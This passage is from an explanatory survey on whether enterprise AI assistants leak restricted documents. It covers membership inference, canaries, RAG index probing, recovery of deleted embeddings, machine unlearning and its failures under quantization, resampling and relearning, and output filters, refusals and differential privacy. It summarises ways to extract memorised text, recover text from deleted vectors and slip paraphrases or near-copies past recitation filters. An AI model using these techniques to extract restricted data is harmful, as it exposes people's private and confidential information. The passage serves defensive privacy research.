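A test may also flag a document because the model trained on a similar one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B models on news stories, many of which exist in several slightly different versions. They set LiRA's threshold for a 1% false positive rate, using models that had trained on no version of the story. When a model had trained only on a different version from the one being tested, LiRA still classified the tested version as training data 99.7% of the time. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining didn't solve the problem. Paraphrases that shared little wording with the tested version had much less effect.

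If Bob's employer trained a model on a draft of the pay policy but not on the final file, the test might wrongly flag the final file. This would matter in a dispute over which file the company used, but less to HR, because the draft could contain the same bonus figure.

Training on related documents can raise the score too. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, scientific papers that the model had never seen became more predictable after it trained on other papers. Their log-probability rose by an average of 0.042 per token, almost twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from being in the training data itself. An auditor who compared the pay policy with cooking recipes could conclude that the model had trained on the policy when it had trained only on other HR documents.

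A test can also miss a training document if it checks a different version of the text. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, a simple loss test no longer flagged it. That change is artificial, and a random token raises the loss by itself, but a different file format can have a similar effect. Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of some papers and found that the effect of training on text taken from the PDFs was about 35% as large as on the source text, though the estimate is imprecise.

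A negative result is even weaker evidence that the model hasn't learned the document's content than that the document wasn't in the training data. The model could have learned the bonus figure from an email that shares no sentence with the policy. Researchers also use membership inference to check whether unlearning has worked and whether permissions built into a model hold, and a reassuring score has the same limits.

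### Why a score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that these tests can't give a court convincing evidence about a commercial model. To accuse a developer of training on a text x, the accuser has to show that the result would be unlikely if the developer hadn't. The relevant false positive rate is

FPR = P(the test flags x | the model was trained without x)

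This is a probability over many possible training runs, so estimating it would require retraining the model many times without x. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and they couldn't afford the training even if they did.

People who claim that a model was trained on a restricted document usually measure their test's false positive rate by running it on other texts that the model can't have seen and counting how many it flags. That rate may be a poor estimate of how often the test would flag the restricted document on models trained without it. The document might happen to be unusually easy for the model to predict, and the comparison texts may differ from it in date or style, as they did in the WikiMIA benchmark.

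*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes comparing how well a model predicts a published text with how well it predicts drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. The Harry Potter version would still be more predictable to a model that had never trained on the novels, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. In a company, emails that quote the pay policy could likewise make the policy more predictable to a model that had never trained on it.

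The objection is weaker for an organization that fine-tunes its own models, because it already knows whether a document was in the training data. It also knows the training procedure, so it can train an adapter several times with and without the document and measure how much of a trace the document leaves.

### Planting a random string

Zhang and colleagues do accept three kinds of evidence: extraction of a long passage, a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text's word choice), and a canary (a planted random string). The mathematics is simplest for the canary.

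Suppose HR makes a list of 1,000 random codes, picks one at random and puts it in the pay policy. Later, an auditor measures a model's loss on all 1,000 codes and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the chosen code, that code is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. In general, if the auditor raises an alarm when the code is among the top k of N candidates,

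FPR ≤ k / N

The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, but the guarantee holds only if HR picked the code at random and the choice didn't affect any other text the model trained on. A meaningless code is more likely to meet the second condition than a character's name, because people are unlikely to write about it. For web pages, Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the random code in the page's source code, where a crawler would collect it but readers wouldn't see it.

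The owner has to plant the string before training, so the test can't settle suspicions about existing models. It also detects only copies that contain the string. If someone retyped the policy without the code, the model could learn the bonus figure and the test would not detect it.

One short string in one document may also affect the model too little to detect. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that planting the same sequence many times can reveal training that would otherwise go undetected, even in models that memorize little. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) plants slightly different versions of the sequence instead, which may be more likely to survive software that removes exact duplicates.

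### Testing a whole collection

Evidence that is too weak to show that one document was in the training data can add up over many documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has multiple documents. Testing a whole collection at once is called dataset inference.

Banaei and colleagues measured how large the collection has to be by comparing inserted documents with their matched partners, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. With their near-ideal reference model, they needed 13 pairs to detect the training 80% of the time. They needed 14 with a separately trained model that had used the same data in a different order, and 87 with an earlier public version of the model, which is the reference an outsider is most likely to have.

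These numbers depend on a close match between the comparison texts and the documents being tested, and adding documents doesn't correct a poor match. When the researchers compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with unseen posts from question-and-answer sites, the test wrongly concluded more than 99.9% of the time that the papers were in the training data. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tries to generate the missing comparison texts with a language model. In one of its experiments, without a correction for the artificial text, the test classified both a real training set and an unused one as training data, each with a p-value below 0.001.

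A company could avoid the matching problem by randomly holding back half of a set of similar documents before sending the rest to a vendor that has promised not to train on them. If the vendor's next model predicted the files that were sent consistently better than the ones held back, the company would have good evidence that the vendor broke its promise. As with a planted string, the random choice makes the comparison fair, provided the files don't influence other training data.

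The result would apply to the whole collection, but an ACL restricts access to individual documents. The result could show that the vendor had trained on HR files without showing that the pay policy was one of them.

### Testing whether a document is in the index

Researchers use "membership inference" not only for tests of training data but also for tests of whether a document is in a RAG system's search index. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) includes both meanings in one definition. The tests have different implications because a document can be in the index without having been in the training data, and an administrator can delete it from the index.

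An index test looks for signs that the system has retrieved the document. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the tester turns the document into a question and checks how closely the answer matches the document. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, in which the tester asks questions whose answers depend on whether the document is in the index. *E-MIA* (2026) notes that such tests can work even if the system never quotes the document, and *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) presents one that needs only five questions.

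Filtering by permission before the search protects against this, because Bob's questions then retrieve the same chunks whether or not the pay policy is in the index. If the system filters after the search, an unusually short list of results could suggest that it removed something. Neither kind of filter affects a test on the model's weights.

A memorized document can also mislead an index test. If the model answers questions about the pay policy from memory, the tester could wrongly conclude that Bob got past the permission filter. *SMA* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate memory from retrieval by switching retrieval on and off and making small changes to the question. It classifies each text as learned in pretraining, retrieved from the index, or neither. An administrator can run this comparison on the company's own assistant, but an outsider often can't, because many commercial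 services don't let users turn retrieval off.

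## Can a document be removed from the weights when permission is withdrawn?

When Bob leaves HR, an administrator removes him from the HR group. The search then stops returning the pay policy to him, but the model's weights don't change.

Removing Bob from the HR group leaves the policy open to the 12 people still in HR. But all 3,000 employees share one set of weights, so removing the policy from the weights takes it away from HR as well. To cut off only Bob, the company would have to remove the policy from the weights completely and then supply it through retrieval to the people on the ACL. The first step is called unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

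### What a deletion leaves in the index

Sometimes a company has to delete a document from all its systems because a licence has expired or a person named in the file has asked for erasure. Vector databases usually only mark the document's entry as deleted, because physically removing it would require repairing the links between neighboring embeddings that make search fast.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into the database ChromaDB, deleted 500 with the normal command, and read the index file directly. All 500 embeddings were still there, practically unchanged. They also read "deleted" embeddings out of FAISS, using an index type that has no working delete command. For a third database, Weaviate, they showed only that it used more disk space after the deletion than before.

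They then used Vec2Text, an existing model that turns embeddings back into text. From 98 deleted biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places, though the sentences around them were mostly wrong. From 1,000 invented clinical records, it recovered the patient's surname about half the time but never a date of birth or record number. It initially recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey of RAG protection that a low score like this reflects a weak attack and shouldn't be credited to any defense. Chakraborttii and colleagues did recover much better text from such notes after adapting the model to medical language.

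Bob can't do any of this from a chat window because it requires access to the raw files. A database administrator has that access, and so does anyone who obtains a backup. Rebuilding the index clears the live copy, but earlier backups still contain the old embeddings. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted embeddings and destroying the key, which took milliseconds and cut recovery to zero in their tests. This doesn't protect earlier copies either. Still, these are ordinary storage problems, since an administrator can locate every copy of an embedding and overwrite it.

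### Retraining without the document

The standard definition of unlearning compares two ways of producing a model. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget and R the rest. A is the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and U is the unlearning procedure. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give a version that requires, for every set B of possible models,

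P(U(A(D), F, R) is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(A(R) is in B) + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained without F, and the unlearning is exact. Anything looser is approximate.

The simplest exact method is to delete the document from the training data and train again. Another exact method, which takes less computation, divides the data into shards in advance. A 2025 European Data Protection Board (EDPB) report describes the best-known version, SISA. Each document goes into only one shard, and the developer trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' answers. When someone withdraws a document, the developer retrains only the model for its shard. With 20 equal shards, that takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining.

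Most of the saving disappears if copies of the document are scattered across shards. Forty drafts of the pay policy, assigned at random to 20 shards, would land in about 17 of them. The company would need to group the drafts before training. It would also have to choose a sharded design from the start, because nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B to a sharded one afterwards (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

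Retraining a large model from scratch is often prohibitively expensive, and regulators and scholars disagree about whether anyone can demand it. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the positions under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Juliussen and colleagues argue that a person has a legal basis to request full retraining, because it is the only method with a proven guarantee of removal. The French regulator, CNIL, holds that a company may in principle reject an erasure request when retraining would cost too much. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it may help an employee named in a file but not a company trying to protect a bonus figure.

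Removing a document is much easier for Bob's employer than for the developer of a large model. If the company fine-tuned a downloaded model on its own files, it can repeat the fine-tuning from the original download without the policy. This achieves exact unlearning of whatever the fine-tuning added from the policy, and requires one more fine-tuning run. If the policy had its own adapter, the company can discard that adapter, which takes even less work. Neither method removes anything the downloaded model had already learned from a public copy.

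Even perfect retraining can expose other people's data. *Privacy Ripple Effects*, described earlier, found that deleting some email addresses and repeating the fine-tuning made others extractable. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few of the data contributors can reconstruct essentially all the training data, under any definition of unlearning that retraining satisfies. Grasshoff and colleagues note that someone who can query the model before and after a deletion can also learn about the deleted document from the differences. For example, if Bob saved the assistant's answers in April, he could compare them with its answers in June.

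### Changing the weights instead

Approximate methods start from the trained model and adjust it, usually by minimizing a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The first term penalizes the model for information it retains about the unwanted text. The second keeps its behavior on other text the same, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Ordinary training minimizes −log p(y | x), where y is the text the model should produce after x, so gradient ascent uses

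L_forget = log p(y | x)

This term has no lower limit, because the model can always reduce it by making the text even less likely. Without a retain term, minimizing it tends to wreck the model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted text as an answer that people rejected. It compares the text's current probability with its probability in the original model, p₀:

L_forget = (2/β) × log(1 + (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β)

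The ratio starts at 1, where the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. As the ratio approaches zero, the term levels off and the push fades, so the model is less likely to collapse. The constant β controls how quickly the push fades.

A third approach changes the model's internal representations. The best-known version, representation misdirection (RMU), uses

L_forget = ‖h(x) − c × u‖²

where h(x) is the model's activity at one layer while it processes the unwanted text, u is a fixed random direction and c is a large constant. This scrambles what later layers receive when the text comes up. The retain term keeps the activity on other text close to its original pattern.

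### How researchers score forgetting

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. One, TOFU, consists of questions and answers about fictitious authors, who can't have appeared in pretraining data. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, have it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, and check whether it still answers questions about the authors in that portion.

MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles in one set and the Harry Potter novels in another. It measures whether the model can continue passages verbatim, whether it can answer questions about the content, whether a membership inference test still detects the text, and whether the model remains useful on related material it was supposed to keep. Both benchmarks allow comparison with a control model retrained without the text.

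### Rounding the weights

Before deploying a model, operators often quantize it, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization can bring back text that unlearning appeared to have removed.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. Rounding to 4 bits uses steps of 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 5, both values would round to zero and the change would be lost. At 8 bits the steps are about 1.6, so the two values stay different. Unlearning tends to make small changes because large ones damage the model. The learning rates used with MUSE and TOFU are at most a thirtieth of the peak rate used to train Llama 3 8B.

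The table gives results for the Harry Potter set. The scores measure word overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Continuing passages, full precision | Continuing passages, 4-bit | Answering questions, full precision | Answering questions, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
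| Gradient ascent, first retain term | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent, second retain term | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO, first retain term | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 |
| NPO, second retain term | 12.4 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 34.2 |

The first retain term is ordinary training on the text to be kept, and the second penalizes changes in the model's predictions on that text. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. Gradient ascent without a retain term scored zero on the text to be removed at both precisions, but it also scored zero on the text it was meant to keep.

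Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned by methods with a retain term keep, on average, 21% of the knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. These percentages are relative to the original model and don't account for what a model retrained without the novels would score, which on the questions is already about half the original's score. The passage scores are more convincing. The rounded model scores 75.6 and a model that never saw the novels scores 13.6, so the rounded model has clearly kept the text.

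Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy called SURE, which makes larger changes to only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. With NPO and the first retain term, SURE cut the 4-bit passage score from 66.0 to zero. When SURE was used with gradient ascent, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

This failure can happen without an attacker. Bob's employer could test the unlearned model, find no trace of the policy, and then restore much of it by compressing the model to fit on cheaper hardware.

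### Asking many times

Benchmarks usually record only the model's most probable answer. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated how often at least one of k answers would reveal the fact the model was supposed to forget. The results below are for TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
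| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The paper concludes that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but its own control complicates this. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors still produced a matching answer to 62.2% of the questions within 128 attempts, presumably by guessing. The model unlearned with NPO did so for about 12 percentage points more. Similarly, when asked about a news article in MUSE, the retrained model gave the correct new number of a Polish bus route, 669, in one of its 64 attempts.

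Leakage also depended heavily on sampling settings. When the researchers limited the model to its most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU barely rose with the number of attempts. A company can impose that limit on its own assistant, but not on someone who has a copy of the weights.

RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model, finds the ones that leak and adds them to the text to be forgotten. On TOFU, it resisted repeated sampling far better than the other methods without making the model less useful on questions about the remaining authors. It was less effective on the news articles, where its leakage score after 16 attempts was 0.50, compared with 0.77 for NPO. Part of its success on TOFU may come from training against the same kind of score the test uses.

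The 4.1% is also far below the 62.2% for the retrained model, so RULE doesn't make the model behave as if it had never seen the data. If an assistant guessed 5, 8, 10 and 15 percent over hundreds of attempts but never 12, the missing number would be a clue that the bonus is 12 percent. Marino and colleagues warn that a model that forgets a text too thoroughly can reveal that the text was in its training data.

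### Further training

Fine-tuning an unlearned model can restore what it lost. *BLADE* (2026), an unlearning method published in August, nearly eliminated leakage on the smallest task in the TOFU benchmark. A judge model gave its 3-billion-parameter version a leakage score of 0.010, while seven rival methods scored between 0.615 and 1.825. But when the researchers fine-tuned unlearned models for one pass on the forgotten data, both BLADE and PDU, its closest rival on that task, got worse.

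Teaching the model the deleted material again is a severe test of removal. A model that had never seen the data would also learn some of it, and only someone who already has the document could run the test.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a more worrying case for a company, in which unlearned models tended to recover the forgotten text after being fine-tuned on harmless data that contained none of it. The paper attributes this to similar syntax in the two sets of text. If this is right, fine-tuning on new HR documents in the same house style might bring back parts of the old pay policy, even though none of them mentions bonuses. This explanation would also fit the earlier results for Llama-3.1-405B, in which fine-tuning revived books that instruction tuning had suppressed.

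*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a defense that targets minor components of a model's internal representations, which it argues matter for resisting this kind of recovery. SURE addresses rounding and RULE addresses repeated sampling, but a company that compresses its model, lets users retry and fine-tunes every quarter needs a method that withstands all three.

### The argument over what unlearning can promise

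Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals: removal, which means that the training data in question had no influence on the weights, and suppression, which means that the model doesn't output certain content. Most unlearning methods for language models, including NPO and RMU, only suppress content, and the researchers consider them closer to safety training than to deletion. Suppressing a document's text therefore doesn't satisfy a contract or law that requires removal.

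Removing a document doesn't guarantee that the model will stop revealing what it said. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures that could still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because people had photographed him at Disney World. A company that deletes its pay policy may still have the bonus figure in a dozen emails. To be sure of removing the figure, someone would have to decide which other files count as part of the policy, and there is no clear cutoff. Deleting too much damages the model's answers on other subjects.

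They also object to judging a model by its outputs alone. A model can infer something private about a person whose records it never saw, by combining what it learned about similar people with details in a question. People can also put innocuous outputs to harmful use, which no change to the weights can control. They doubt the methods will improve much soon, and suggest that courts and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts instead of expecting perfect results.

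Marino and colleagues accept many of these technical problems, but they want researchers and lawmakers to close the gaps instead of abandoning unlearning. They use "unlearning" only for methods that change a model's parameters, which excludes output filters. Their best examples are uses where partial success is enough, such as removing mislabeled data until a medical system is accurate enough for its purpose.

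Their reply doesn't show that unlearning is a workable way to withdraw permission. They explicitly set aside the right to erasure to concentrate on the EU's AI Act, and an average improvement is of little use to the owner of a particular document. The newer results partly support both sides. Unlearning methods have become much better at particular tests since 2024, contrary to what Bogen and colleagues expected, but RULE's below-chance scores are a good example of suppression without removal.

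### Forgotten by the model, kept in the index

Bob's employer wants the model to forget the policy but still use it when someone in HR asks. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested whether unlearning allows this. They used six methods to unlearn 5% of the TOFU dataset from Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, then put the forgotten facts in the prompt and asked about them.

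The models often couldn't use the facts even when the prompt contained them. On Gemma, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method. After unlearning with RMU, the model answered one question by repeating the syllable "den". Penalizing a text during unlearning evidently also suppresses the model's ability to use it in the prompt. An HR officer who retrieved the pay policy from such a system might get nonsense.

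Peng and colleagues fixed this by adding a third term to the objective that rewards the model for answering as the original did whenever the forgotten text is in the prompt. For the three methods they modified, the average score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen, where 1 is perfect. Answers without the text in the prompt changed by only two or three percentage points, so the new term mostly preserved the forgetting.

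The company needs this arrangement, but protection again depends entirely on the ACL. The model now uses the policy for anyone whose prompt contains it, so a missing permission label would expose the whole policy to Bob. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that context can reintroduce removed knowledge, even after exact unlearning. That context could be another document, such as a slide Bob is allowed to read that gives the bonus for junior engineers and says that seniors get double.

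*When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2024) leaves the weights unchanged and instead adds confidentiality requirements about the forgotten subject to the knowledge base, so that the search retrieves them and the model withholds the answer. An administrator can set this up without access to the weights, but it is pure suppression by Bogen and colleagues' definition. It also depends on the search retrieving the requirements every time, and the requirements have to identify the information to be withheld.

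### What to tell the owner

According to *Delete and Disclose*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of an EDPB (2026) report on erasure requests, organizations should verify that erasure has happened and be able to demonstrate it. That is hard to do for a model, since Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify approximate unlearning.

An operator that retrained its model has the best evidence of removal, most of it in written records. It needs the list of files used for the new training run, a search of those files for drafts and emails that quote the document, and proof that the run started from a model that predates the company's use of the document. It also has to account for every descendant of the old model. Grasshoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for versions that someone fine-tuned, merged or passed on, often without a record. In a company, one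 might be a compressed copy on a salesperson's laptop. The operator has to account for the index and its backups in the same way.

An operator that used an approximate method has to show that the model behaves like one that never saw the document. The ideal comparison is a model retrained without the document, but an operator that has one can deploy it instead. A cheaper option, if the operator plans ahead, is to adapt the canary test. The operator adds decoy policies with randomly chosen bonus figures to the training files and later unlearns them together with the real policy. If the model then consistently ranks those figures unusually high or low among the alternatives, the unlearning has left a trace.

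The company should run these tests on the version of the model that employees use, at its final precision and with its normal sampling settings, and repeat them after each later fine-tuning. It should prompt the model for facts in different words as well as for exact text. A negative membership inference test adds little evidence that the document has been removed.

After retraining, the operator can tell the owner that the current model was built without the document. After approximate unlearning, the operator can say only that the model no longer revealed the document in its tests. If the text was already in a model the operator bought, the operator can delete its own copies and ask the vendor what was in the training data, but it can't promise that the text is gone from the model.

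## Do filters, refusals and differential privacy close the gap?

An operator that can't guarantee a document is gone from the weights can still try to stop the model from revealing its text. The operator can filter the model's output, train the model to refuse certain requests, or fine-tune with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model. Under all three methods, Bob and the head of HR still use the same weights.

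### Matching output against protected text

An output filter compares what the model writes with a collection of protected text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one that runs as the model writes. Their software cuts the protected text into overlapping runs of n tokens, called n-grams, and stores a compact fingerprint of each. Before the model adds a token, the software checks whether it would complete one of these n-grams, and if so, the model has to pick another token.

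The fingerprints for an 800-gigabyte training set took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes if the researchers stored only runs that occurred more than once. The smaller version would miss a pay policy that exists in a single copy, but a company that wants to protect only its own restricted files would have room to store every run. Choosing n, the length of a run, is a compromise because a small n blocks common phrases and a large n lets recognizable passages through.

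Google's Gemini models have a similar filter. When it triggers, the model stops and the software reports "RECITATION" as the reason. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *vertexai.preview.generative models.FinishReason* says this means the response was flagged for "unauthorized citations", while Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says only that the output "may resemble certain data".

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues triggered the stop repeatedly in their experiments on fine-tuned models. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an empty response with the title of the matching book and the start and end positions of the match. The researchers infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that serves the model, though a database of fingerprints labeled with titles and positions could produce the same output.

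The filter lowered some of Gemini's scores but missed a lot of text. *Sapiens* was one of the books that triggered it, yet when the researchers pooled 100 outputs for each excerpt, verbatim passages of 50 or more words still covered 41.6% of the book.

Gemini's filter also appears to check for resemblance without checking who has permission. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a developer complains on Google's developer forum that the filter keeps interrupting text extraction from documents the company has the rights to use. Another post, *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, describes the same problem with a user's own files in Gemini's retrieval tool. These are two anecdotes, but a company using a single list of protected text would have the same problem, because the filter would stop both HR and Bob from quoting the pay policy.

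A filter can account for permissions if it compares each answer only with files the user isn't allowed to quote. Liu and colleagues built a filter like this for their tests of RAG protection. It intervened in 7% to 17% of ordinary answers, depending on the model, but barely changed their accuracy.

### Near-copies, paraphrases and facts

The filter built by Ippolito and colleagues blocks every stored run, but memorized text still got past it with small changes, such as a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". The models made these changes without being told to, because once the filter removes the most probable token, the next most probable is often a slight variation, and the model can then continue from memory. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked overlaps of about 150 characters with its training data, but it missed memorized code with changed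 variable names. When the researchers counted close matches as well as exact ones in ordinary output, they found up to twice as much memorized text.

A paraphrase can get past a filter that looks for exact wording. The pay policy's sentence about bonuses could become "After two years, a senior engineer can get a bonus of up to 12 percent of salary". The longest run this shares with the original is seven words, so a filter that looks for runs of eight would let it through with every fact intact. A filter that blocked "12 percent" would also block many harmless answers.

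In the 2026 test described earlier, the eight-word guard from Liu and colleagues cut 20-token copying to 0.0%, but the questioner still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts, down from 60.0%. The test covered only 40 documents, and the uncertainty ranges for the two recovery figures overlap, so the guard may have done little to protect the facts. After a single question, the questioner had recovered only 3.3% of them, so a company that tested its guard one question at a time would have thought it worked.

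Those facts were in retrieved documents, so the 48.3% doesn't estimate how much the questioner could recover from the model's weights. A model recalls a memorized document less reliably than it reads one, so the rate for weights would probably be lower. But the guard checks only the wording of the answer, so it would miss a recalled fact just as it misses a retrieved one.

In another part of the study, human judges compared answers with their sources. The guard reduced the share of answers that revealed substantial content from 33.3% to zero on Qwen3-8B, but only from 66.7% to 38.9% on Phi-4-14B. Each figure comes from 18 answers.

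Published results on these defenses are probably too favorable. Of the 118 studies in the survey, 108 report that their method improved protection, but only 11 tested it against someone who could ask several questions and adapt to the replies.

### Data loss prevention

Many companies already run data loss prevention (DLP) software, which uses patterns and rules to find sensitive content, such as card numbers, health records and financial data, in outgoing emails and files. They can run it on a model's answers too.

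Bhatt and colleagues object that DLP software can't tell whether an answer to Bob came from training data he isn't allowed to read. When a mail server forwards an attachment, the software can look up the file's label, but a model's answer has no such label. Training on each file adjusted the same weights, and nothing records which file contributed to which word.

DLP software is still useful for content that is sensitive no matter who asks. Nobody needs the assistant to recite a customer's card number, so the company can block every card number without knowing its source. The software works less well on confidential business matters, which have no fixed format. Liu and colleagues cite an enterprise confidentiality filter that caught only 74.35% of the queries it should have caught when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

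### Refusals

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of unwanted requests and rewarding it for declining them. This makes a refusal the most probable reply to similar requests, but the model can learn to refuse without losing the text it would otherwise have produced. In Llama-3.1-405B, fine-tuning on novels brought back much of the verbatim recall that instruction tuning had suppressed.

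Safety training makes accidental recitation much rarer. When Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues gave plot summaries to the ordinary version of GPT-4o, it wrote new prose that fitted the plot. Across 81 books, no exact match exceeded 26 words. An employee who uses an assistant normally would therefore see far less memorized text than the assistant's weights contain.

But a refusal depends on recognizing that a request calls for restricted information. If Bob only asks for help with an email to a job candidate, nothing in his request signals a need to refuse, even if the bonus figure ends up in the draft. The company would also need the model to refuse Bob but answer HR. Only a line in the prompt would identify who is asking, so the model would be making the permission decision.

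### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy acts during training and comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

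P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A small ε means any single record has little effect on which model training produces. δ is a small amount by which the limit set by ε can be exceeded, and developers usually set it close to zero.

Suppose a model that never saw the pay policy would have a 0.1% chance of telling Bob "12 percent" by guessing. If the policy is one record and δ is negligible, training on it with ε = 1 can raise that chance to at most 0.27%. At ε = 5 the limit is about 15%, and at ε = 8 there is practically no limit.

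The guarantee also holds whatever people later do with the model, as long as they don't use the record again. It doesn't weaken if Bob asks a thousand questions, or if the company rounds the weights or fine-tunes the model on unrelated files. The approximate unlearning methods in the previous section lack this protection.

In the usual method, DP-SGD, the software calculates how each training example would change the weights, limits each change to a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Noor and colleagues applied it to the four small models in their experiment with planted email addresses and phone numbers. At ε = 5, they recovered none of the values in 9,600 attempts, even when a value had appeared 50 times in the training data. They also recovered none when they drew ten random samples for each value.

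The noise was essential. When the size of the changes was limited but no noise was added, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 38.7% of the values with 20 copies and all of them with 50. Gemma-3-1B reproduced 83.3% of the values with 50 copies, more than it did without the limit.

Differential privacy covers only the stage of training that used it. Google pretrained VaultGemma-1B, one of the four models, with differential privacy, but that guarantee did not cover the values that Noor and colleagues added in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the model without DP-SGD, it still reproduced many of the most repeated values.

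### Twenty related records

The standard guarantee protects one record, but the bonus figure may be in many. Suppose it appears in 20 drafts and emails, and each is a separate record. Let D₀ be the full dataset, and remove the related records one at a time until D₂₀ contains none of them. With δ = 0, each removal can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so

P(M(D₀) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ … ≤ e^(20ε) × P(M(D₂₀) is in S)

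If training protects each record at ε = 1, a group of 20 records is protected only at ε = 20. Including the group can then change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million, which is no practical limit on what the model may reveal. To protect all 20 records at ε = 1, the company would have to train with ε = 0.05 for each one and add much more noise. A δ above zero also grows with the size of the group. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5 per record, the added term for 20 records exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits anything.

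One document may count as several records. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) treats each 512-token sequence as a record. A 1,000-token pay policy would then be two records, and 40 drafts of it would be 80.

The differential privacy guarantee is a worst-case limit, and actual leakage can be far below it. Fifty copies at ε = 5 give a group ε of 250, which provides no meaningful guarantee, yet Noor and colleagues extracted none of the values. Their result is encouraging, but it covers only their attacks on models of one to two billion parameters, and a group ε of 250 doesn't rule out that a better attack would succeed.

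A company could define everything from HR as one record, so that the guarantee covers the whole group. The noise would have to hide the department's entire contribution. Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting large groups of related records would make a model unusable. They don't measure this, but in experiments, protecting even single records makes models substantially worse.

### What the noise costs

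Noor and colleagues also tested their models on two ordinary tasks from the fine-tuning data: sorting news stories into four topics, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning with and without differential privacy at ε = 5.

| Model | News topics, without | News topics, with | Sentence pairs, without | Sentence pairs, with |
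|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
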